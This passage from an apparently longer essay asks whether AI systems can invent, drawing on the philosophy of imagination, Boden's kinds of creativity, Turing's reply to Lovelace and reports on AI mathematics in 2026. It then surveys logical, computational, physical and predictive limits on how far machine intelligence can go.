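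The question is hard partly because people use the word "imagine" for different things. It can mean forming a mental image of a burning building, or pretending that the building is on fire, which treats a statement as part of a story and doesn't require an image. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume thought that imagination always involves images, but many philosophers now disagree. Neil Van Leeuwen notes that a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* can imagine that elves live forever, although picturing it would take too long. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the animation studio Pixar, has aphantasia, which means he reports having no mental images at all, but it would be odd to say that he has no imagination.

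Philosophers also disagree about whether supposing is a kind of imagining. An economist might suppose that a certain candidate wins an election and then work out what would happen to prices. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft count this as imagining. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson does not, because she thinks imagining means simulating an experience, while supposing means only accepting a statement for the sake of argument. Bence Nanay denies that any single process in the brain corresponds to the word "imagination". He accepts the word in everyday conversation but wants scientists to study mental imagery instead.

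In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) tries to break imagination down into states that philosophers already accept, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. On his view, believing that the Moon could have been made of blue cheese is one way of imagining that it is. He concludes that an engineer who gave an artificial mind these ordinary states would not have to add a separate faculty of imagination. Chasid, in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, objects that the reduction fails for unbidden daydreams and for what people imagine when reading fiction, because these do not function as beliefs or desires do.

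Whether a large language model can imagine depends on which theory of imagination is right. If imagination requires images, a model that handles only text cannot imagine. If supposition is enough, it can, since it can reason from an assumption it does not accept. If Langland-Hassan is right, the answer depends on whether the model has beliefs and desires, which is just as controversial. Nobody can therefore use a theory of imagination to show that machines will or won't invent things.

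Amy Kind and Peter Kung distinguish between using imagination to look beyond the world and using it to learn about the world. LeCun's complaint that language models cannot imagine the consequences of an action concerns only the second use. Someone who imagines carrying a sofa into a new flat learns something only if the imagined sofa keeps its size and obeys the laws of physics. LeCun wants his world models to provide constraints of this sort.

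However, some useful imagining needs very little physics. Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo asked people to imagine tying a light object to a heavy one. If Aristotle was right, the light object should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. This contradiction refutes the theory, and anyone who can reason from a supposition can find the contradiction without forming a mental picture. Language models reason from a supposition whenever they write a proof by contradiction.

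Most contemporary philosophers think imagination often helps with creative work but is not necessary for it. So researchers can study whether machines can invent by looking at what the machines produce.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the most widely used account of creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines it as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to history. If a twelve-year-old who had never read *Macbeth* compared sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she would be creative in the first sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. A language model's training data includes *Macbeth* and most of what anybody has published, so its users have to find out whether an idea that seems new came from that data.

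Boden separates three ways of being creative:

- *Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. A physicist who compares an atom to the solar system is doing this.
- *Exploratory creativity* finds new things within an accepted style or theory, such as another Impressionist painting or another molecule of a known type.
- *Transformational creativity* changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. In classical portraits, a face in profile could have only one eye, because the painter showed it from a single viewpoint. The Cubists dropped that rule, and in *The Weeping Woman* (1937) Picasso put both eyes on the same side of the face.

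In an article for IAI, a website about philosophy and ideas, Boden argued that the last kind is not the hardest for a computer, even though it has to follow its program. Evolutionary programs make random changes to their own rules, and engineers have used them to design engines. The hard part is telling which changes are worth keeping. When such programs produced pictures, a person usually had to choose the good ones.

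Boden saw the same problem with combinations. A computer can put any two ideas side by side, but most of the results are senseless. JAPE, a program that made up riddles, avoided nonsense by filling in templates, producing riddles such as "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." She regarded this as exploratory. She thought that to make subtler jokes, a computer would need knowledge as rich as ours and equally subtle ways of linking ideas and judging the links, and she told her readers not to expect this soon.

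Language models now have the knowledge needed for invention, and they easily link ideas from distant subjects. Judging the value of new ideas remains difficult outside a few fields. In Go, a program can find out whether a move leads to a win, and in formal mathematics it can check whether a proof is valid, but it has no comparable way to check whether a new definition is worth having.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

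Doubts about machine originality are older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned against exaggerating its powers and wrote that it could not "originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's lack of evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself did not rule out a machine that could. Turing added that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, the Analytical Engine could too.

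He then addressed the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from something a teacher taught them or follow from well-known principles. Learning from others therefore can't rule out originality in machines unless it also rules it out in people.

Turing preferred to test a different version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had done his calculations carelessly. He suspected that philosophers and mathematicians overlook how machines can surprise us because they assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Working out the consequences can be a discovery. For example, the usual axioms of mathematics fit on one page, and people have spent more than a century finding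 out what they imply.

A person's surprise at his own mistakes is poor evidence that a machine is original, and Turing expected critics to say so. His proposal for learning machines is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested that engineers could build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Lovelace's description does not fit a machine that learns, because its makers need not know how to do what it learns to do. Nobody at Anthropic could have given a computer step-by-step instructions for proving the Riemann hypothesis.

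In discussing whether machines could be creative, Turing compared most human minds to a lump of nuclear fuel too small for a chain reaction, because an idea given to such a mind produces, on average, less than one new idea. He called a few minds "supercritical" because they turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

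The best-known example of a machine surprising people came in March 2016, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals had learned not to play in such positions. DeepMind had trained part of the program to predict human moves, and that part gave this one a probability of about one in ten thousand. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, Lee won with a move that the program had rated just as unlikely.

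Move 37 was exploratory, since AlphaGo could change neither the rules of Go nor its own aim of winning. But the move looks closer to transformational if the rules include professionals' unwritten ones about good play, since many professionals changed how they played after studying AlphaGo and its successors. Whether a machine has changed the rules of a field therefore depends on which rules one counts.

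### Proving theorems and inventing concepts

The argument over originality is now fiercest in mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he ended his prize lecture by suggesting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as produce proofs.

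In an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman said he was quite confident that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He had just announced that he was joining an AI company. Understanding AI says he was joining OpenAI's safety team, while Freiberger and Thomas say he was joining Google DeepMind. Either job would give him a professional interest in the subject, but he said he wanted to use the attention to bring people into AI safety, which would not obviously promote an employer's products.

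Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician known for his work on black holes, called the prediction irresponsible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that it rests on a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. He thinks the creative core of the subject is finding concepts that make theorems easy to understand.

Klainerman's best example comes from the history of algebra. The quadratic formula taught in school solves any equation of the second degree, and similar formulas exist for the third and fourth degrees. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Abel's original proof settled the question but is now almost forgotten, while Galois's idea became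 the basis of much of modern algebra. Klainerman argues that machines have so far produced results like Abel's, and that Tsimerman gives no good reason to expect them to produce ideas like Galois's.

Adriana Braga and Robert Logan made a broader version of this argument in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017). They listed imagination, curiosity, intuition, purpose and humour among the human qualities that believers in the singularity leave out when they treat intelligence as computation. Klainerman's similar list includes taste, wisdom, faith and competitiveness. Such lists rightly show that people do more than calculate, but they do not show that invention needs every quality listed, and some great mathematicians have had little wisdom outside mathematics.

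Klainerman also argues that language models learn only from finished work. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that he looked for them afterwards. A published paper leaves out the images and false starts that led to it, so a model trained on papers has no record of how anyone arrived at a new concept. But students have no access to Einstein's unwritten thoughts either, and some of them still have new ideas. Developers also train recent models on the models' own attempts at problems, as Klainerman mentions in a note, and those attempts include many false starts.

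### A loss function for general relativity

Developers train a neural network to reduce a *loss function*, a number that measures how badly the network does at a task such as predicting the next word. They repeatedly calculate the *gradient*, which shows how to adjust the network slightly to reduce the loss, and make that adjustment. Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. He also asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?"

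Mercury's orbit shows why it is worth asking whether machines can invent. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the orbit turned slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly one-eightieth of a degree) a century. In Newton's theory, the force of gravity falls with the square of the distance. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall removed the error by changing the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016. A program that only made small changes to reduce its prediction error might have done the same. Einstein's general relativity also gives the right figure, but no series of small improvements to Newton's formula leads to it, because Einstein gave up the idea of gravity as a force and described it as the curvature of space and time.

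However, the gradient in machine learning is a direction for adjusting the network, and the network does not have to change theories gradually. Once trained, it can propose an idea that is nothing like the previous one. The loss function also does not have to specify a discovery for training to produce a system that makes it. Evolution selected human ancestors for survival and reproduction, neither of which depended on general relativity, but it produced Einstein, who discovered the theory. Klainerman accepts that optimisation can produce unexpected abilities, though he thinks they stay within a prescribed space of possibilities. Evolution is a possible counterexample, but it took a very long time and does not show that training language models will work as well.

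Whether machines can invent is harder to answer if it depends on feedback. A computer can check a proof written in Lean as soon as it is finished, but mathematicians can take decades to recognise a good concept, which is too long for a developer to wait for each training signal. Galois, for example, died in 1832, and his main paper did not appear in print until 1846.

A faster substitute might be to reward definitions that make many known proofs shorter, which a computer can measure. Douglas Lenat tried something related in the 1970s with his program AM, which began with simple ideas about sets, altered them, and kept the results that scored well on rules for what is interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and several well-known conjectures, then ran out of interesting ideas. Lenat later concluded that AM had worked partly because he wrote its concepts in a programming language close to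 mathematics, so small random changes to them often made sense. AM is evidence that a machine can reach concepts nobody gave it, but also that a fixed measure of interest can soon stop being useful.

Bessis complains in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians hardly reward concepts, since in their profession "definitions are worth zero points". AI companies that want recognition have the same incentive to pursue famous theorems, which may partly explain the lack of celebrated machine-made definitions.

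### Whether understanding is the point

Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, avoided predicting what AI would be able to do. According to Freiberger and Thomas, he told the congress that mathematicians should put more value on checking and explaining solutions. He thought AI tools could contribute least to the most valuable step, making a result part of what every new generation learns. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a public lecture at the congress, assumes that AI will be capable of research and asks what the goals of research are. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue.

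These are good reasons for people to keep doing mathematics, but they are not evidence about whether machines can invent. If the product of mathematics is human understanding, then a machine working alone produces none, however original its work. A self-improving AI system would need ideas that work, whether or not anyone understood them. In that respect, Tsimerman's prediction matters more for the singularity than Tao's advice does.

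### The mathematics of 2026

Both young amateurs and famous laboratories could solve open problems with AI this year. Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) describes a 23-year-old who used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 on a list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The question had been open for 60 years, and the solution took just over 80 minutes. This is exploratory creativity, since Erdős had asked the question and the concepts for answering it already existed. It also shows that some open problems have received little attention, since few mathematicians will have spent years on this one.

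*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more impressive case, in which a general-purpose AI system settled a prominent open problem without help, using a construction that experts had missed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, judged that the work met the standard of the best journals. Finding a surprising construction is more than routine exploration, and it may well involve combining ideas that people had kept apart. But the system was answering a question that people had posed, in terms they already used.

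OpenAI's largest claim is harder to assess. On 8 September, the company announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem like the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

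OpenAI's solution is a flow that breaks down under a specially designed outside force. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but Klainerman, who has spent his career studying such equations, says we learn little about real fluids from the result. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth from all but an unusual set of starting conditions, which remains unsolved.

The proof is also less secure than the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's solution has a Lean version too, but in October, Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen reported that it differs from the written argument. They concluded that checking the Lean version does not show that the written one is correct. The problem is still solved if the Lean version states the official problem accurately and its proof is complete, even if the written argument contains mistakes. But people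 have to check that the statement is accurate, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it was given.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Klainerman believes many of the results are correct, but objects that they arrived all at once with little explanation of the main ideas, leaving mathematicians to find them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medallist, said the release had "annihilated" his field of research. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of invention for now, because nobody has worked out how many are correct, important and based on a new idea.

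It can also be hard to tell whose idea a result was. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Levent Alpöge on an AI-assisted research program, credits the ideas behind it to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The division of labour is clearer when AI translates existing proofs into Lean. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites one such project, on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. An AI agent called Gauss completed it, but Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues had found the proofs years earlier.

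The Riemann proof is the best candidate for something more than exploration. In an essay written before it appeared, Klainerman explained how to judge such a result. A proof can settle a famous conjecture through a new concept, a powerful extension of known methods, or calculations that nobody could have done before. Only a new concept would support Tsimerman's prediction about definitions. Until people understand Alpöge's enormous proof, they cannot say which of these it is.

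Some evidence suggests that AI does not yet use concepts as Klainerman would like. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs in Euclid's *Elements*, in which each theorem cites earlier ones. The citations in two AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as AI citations were to human ones, and the pattern held across different models. The AI proofs tended to build long chains from basic tools, where people would cite a later and more powerful result. That is almost the opposite of inventing a concept that makes a theorem easy. But a machine that does not get tired has less need of shortcuts, and Euclid's theorems are elementary, so the style may not carry over to research.

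### Research ideas and word tests

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford tested machine-generated ideas outside mathematics in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 experts in language processing to each write a research proposal, and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. They edited all the proposals into one style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers thought the AI proposals were slightly less feasible. When the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

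In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and his colleagues randomly assigned proposals from the first study to 43 researchers, who carried them out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

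The two studies together are better evidence than either alone, because an idea can seem original on paper but turn out to be trivial or unworkable. They support Boden's view that the hard part is recognising which new ideas are valuable. Most of the ideas combined or extended known techniques, so the studies tested combinational and exploratory creativity. The studies are also old for this field. The model that wrote the proposals dates from 2024, and today's systems can test many of their own ideas before proposing them, at least where the work is done on a computer.

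Psychologists use much simpler tests of *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different ideas. In one, people name ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores how far apart they are. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on this test in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth did better still.

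The test measures only the ability to name words that are far apart in meaning, such as "microscope" and "elephant". Combinational creativity also requires joining them into an idea. GPT-4 also chose "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common word among people appeared in fewer than 2% of theirs. A single list from the model can therefore look original even though many of its lists are alike. The duplicate research ideas and the similar proofs of Euclid's theorems show the same lack of variety, which supports the worry that copies of a single AI researcher would duplicate one another's work.

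### What would count as transformational

There is no clear case yet of a machine changing the rules of a science. Such a case would be a concept that was not in the training data, that no person had suggested, and that let researchers ask or answer questions they could not have asked before. Researchers would also have to adopt it because it was useful, which excludes the many odd definitions a program can generate at random. Group theory and curved space-time would easily have met these criteria if a machine had invented them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity quotes Einstein and his colleague Leopold Infeld, who thought that raising a new question often mattered more than solving one. By that standard, a machine that posed a problem that occupied mathematicians for years would also be a strong candidate.

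Mathematicians could look for early signs of a transformation by counting how often people use machine-introduced definitions in the shared library of Lean proofs. This would take years rather than decades. Frequent use would not in itself amount to a transformation, since a definition can be useful without changing anything fundamental.

Demis Hassabis has suggested a quicker test: training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory would be new only to the machine, but that would be enough to answer Klainerman's question about Newton and Einstein. The test would be difficult to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, and researchers who know the theory could reveal it through their questions. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because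 nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

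## Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Even a very intelligent machine would have to obey general relativity, so it could not send a signal faster than light. Mathematicians and physicists have found many such limits, and sceptics sometimes cite them as reasons to doubt that machines can far surpass people. A limit supports this doubt only if it restricts machines more than it restricts people, or if it is close to what people can already do.

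### Logic

The first proofs that machines cannot do certain things date from the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can always tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, that receives the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H's prediction is wrong, so H cannot exist.

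Turing proved that no single method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but people and machines can still settle particular cases. For example, Fermat's last theorem states that the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of another, and the same is true of higher powers. A program that searched for an exception, and stopped only if it found one, would run forever, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994. First-order logic, a standard language for mathematical reasoning, has a similar limit, since no algorithm can always tell whether a statement follows from a set of axioms. But *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* points out that an algorithm can find a proof whenever one exists. If there is no proof, the algorithm may search forever, and people have no general method for avoiding this either.

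In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a related limit on mathematics. It applies to any set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, has proofs a computer could check, and is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "these axioms cannot prove this statement". The axioms cannot prove it, because doing so would make them inconsistent, and so the statement is true.

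The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this limit applies to machines but not to people, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A computer that does mathematics follows fixed rules, so it is equivalent to some set of axioms and cannot prove the corresponding Gödel statement. A mathematician who studies the rules can see that the statement is true. They conclude that the human mind is not a computer, because for any computer, the mathematician can do something it cannot.

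The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and the mathematician cannot know whether rules as complicated as those of a whole mind are consistent. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and the computer can prove that too. Experts have been wrong about the consistency of even short sets of axioms. In 1902, Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from a few axioms he had chosen himself, when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

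People also have the kind of blind spot that Lucas found in machines. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This does not make Lucas unintelligent, and a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel statement is no better evidence that the machine is unintelligent.

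Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and both people and language models sometimes do. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) describes a limit on comprehension that holds even for minds that make mistakes and do not reason purely by deduction. The limit applies to any real-world entity, so it gives people no advantage over machines. The paper compares it to the speed of light, a limit that never reduced support for building faster particle accelerators.

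Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates Penrose's claim that no computer can do everything the human mind does from his claim that human thought may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers cannot perform. The second claim would limit today's computers but not every possible machine, since, as Chalmers suggested, engineers could try to build a device that worked as the brain does.

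### Computational complexity

Many problems that computers can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no choices and can find the best combination only by trying them all. Twenty choices give about a million combinations, and each further choice doubles the number. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle only 20 more choices in the same time. Walsh makes a similar point about runaway growth, arguing that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially.

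A better method may avoid trying every combination, and the most famous open question in computer science is how often such methods exist. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but a large one seems hard to solve. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), if P and NP are the same, some algorithm could solve enormous sudokus, find the best global shipping routes, break the strongest encryption and automate mathematical proofs. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no machine will have an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

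That would still leave a great deal for an intelligent machine to do, because a problem counts as intractable if its worst cases are, even when most cases that come up in practice are easy. Finding the shortest route through a list of places is a standard example of a hard problem, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, researchers have found a route within 0.05% of the best possible length. TU Graz, a technical university in Austria, reports that its researchers have developed a new way to weigh up conflicting arguments, a task that quickly overwhelms standard algorithms in complicated cases. They translated the task into more efficient formulas, passed these to existing problem-solving programs and got exact answers in milliseconds. They tested the method with the Dutch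 police, on a tool that handles reports of fraud.

Walsh accepts that AI relies on such shortcuts but notes that they can only be so good. In one standard problem, each of many conditions depends on three yes-or-no choices and rules out only one of their eight combinations. Someone who makes all the choices at random will satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P and NP are the same, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better result, even when it is possible to satisfy every condition. This ceiling is real, but it limits only what a method can guarantee, and it applies to people too.

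*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains secure. If so, machines can become much more useful without exceeding any limit that complexity theorists believe in.

### A claimed proof about human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used complexity theory to argue for a much lower ceiling. They claimed to prove that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that nobody could do it in a realistic amount of time. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accepted for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle.

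They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to create such a program from examples of situations and what people do in them. They made the task unrealistically easy. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing at choosing a response that a person might give, and the engineer needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

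The proof works by contradiction and relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no efficient method can solve this puzzle. But if Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could use it to solve the puzzle efficiently, by training a program on some of the examples and testing it on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the answers were predictable. Because this would contradict Hirahara's result, van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no efficient learning method for human-like behaviour exists.

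They concluded from this that any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", which might seem human in casual tests but would be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argued that engineers could not avoid the problem by building separate models of language, perception and reasoning and then combining them. An efficient way to do that would also be an efficient method for the whole task, which the proof rules out.

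*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The examples in Hirahara's puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns as hard to learn as a secret code. Human behaviour is much more restricted. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail to solve Hirahara's puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

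Guerzhoy also showed that the argument leads to false conclusions. It doesn't rely on any facts about people, so the same steps would prove that a computer cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. They would even prove that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

This objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the proof, also published the reply in 2026. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. He allows that someone might repair the argument, but they would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, or of some important part of it, that no machine can learn. They would also have to deal with learning systems whose design happens to suit the task, as the design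 of some neural networks suits images.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical systems, a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks no efficient process could do this has to believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy admits that the second option is logically possible, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave against Chalmers's argument from evolution.

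Even if the proof had been sound, it would have limited how closely machines can imitate people, not how capable they can be. The strongest chess programs do not play the moves that people would, and a machine could be better at chemistry than any person without behaving like a person.

### Physics

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the 20 watts that power a human brain would be enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

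Estimates of the brain's computing speed are far lower. Moravec estimated ten trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed several estimation methods and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Landauer's bound is seven million times that.

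But an ordinary chip may erase thousands of bits in a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two long numbers. If each operation took 10,000 erasures, Carlsmith's figure would come to 10¹⁹ erasures a second, and the bound would be only about 700 times higher. His figure also describes a computer that could match the brain, rather than the brain itself, whose neurons do not do arithmetic on long numbers. The comparison therefore suggests that there is room for improvement at the same power, but how much is very uncertain. A computer could also get round the bound in principle, because Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can calculate without erasing anything along the way.

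Other bounds are much higher. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated a similar limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach it, a one-kilogram computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees, so nobody expects to build one. But a computer 10²⁷ times slower would still do about 500 million times as many operations a second as Carlsmith estimates the brain does.

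The speed of light restricts the size of a machine, because signals take time to travel between distant parts. Signal delay restricts brains much more severely. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around a thousandth of a second to travel ten centimetres. Light travels 300 kilometres in the same time.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, accepts that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense of infinite computation in a finite time, but says today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into computers would still create a vastly different world. Physics therefore sets no limit on computing power near the human level, but this doesn't establish how much intelligence the extra computing power would produce.

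### Prediction

Some future events cannot be predicted because nobody can measure the present precisely enough. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new simulation soon looked nothing like the original. Systems in which small errors grow like this are called *chaotic*.

A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of measurements but cannot recover information that they do not contain. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the initial error a thousand times smaller, but after 20 days the error has doubled ten times and is about as large as the initial error with the old instruments. A thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore adds about 20 days of forecast, and a millionfold improvement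 adds about 40. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. Lorenz calculated in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, which would limit detailed forecasts to roughly two weeks, however good the instruments. Ordinary forecasts are already useful for about ten days ahead, so in this case the ceiling is close to what people can do with the help of computers.

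But people can often achieve a goal without a long forecast. A pilot who cannot predict the next gust can still land by correcting for each one as it comes, and a city can build flood defences without knowing when the next storm will arrive. A machine that reacted faster or planned for more possibilities would do better than people at such tasks, even if it could not predict any further ahead.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a limit that applies even when there are no measurement errors. He argues that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that even someone who knows their exact rules can find out what they will do only by working through every step. A faster machine would get the answer sooner, but a more intelligent one could not skip any steps. This would prevent a superintelligence from working out everything about the world by pure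 thought. It gives people no advantage, because they have to work through the same steps more slowly.

### Speed and perfect play

Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence measure with Shane Legg, also asks whether faster thinking is more intelligent thinking. Suppose engineers simulate a society on a computer and then double the computer's speed. The simulated people think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast, so they notice no change. If only the people speed up, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, but they learn less about the world in each hour of their own time. If only their surroundings speed up, they get more information and less time to think about it. Hutter argues that either change can improve decisions, but that there is probably a limit to what a mind can do with a fixed amount of information or a fixed capacity to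 process it.

Hutter therefore predicts that growing computing power would cause a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. This conflicts with the scenario of Chan and colleagues, in which better software could set off an explosion before new chips arrive. But Hutter gives no detailed argument for his view, and he admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, because some programs find better answers when they search for longer.

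Hutter's clearest examples of a ceiling come from games. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn a strategy that never loses, and no superintelligence could play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line to the end of the game, but no practical computer could do this, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching the ceiling. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player.

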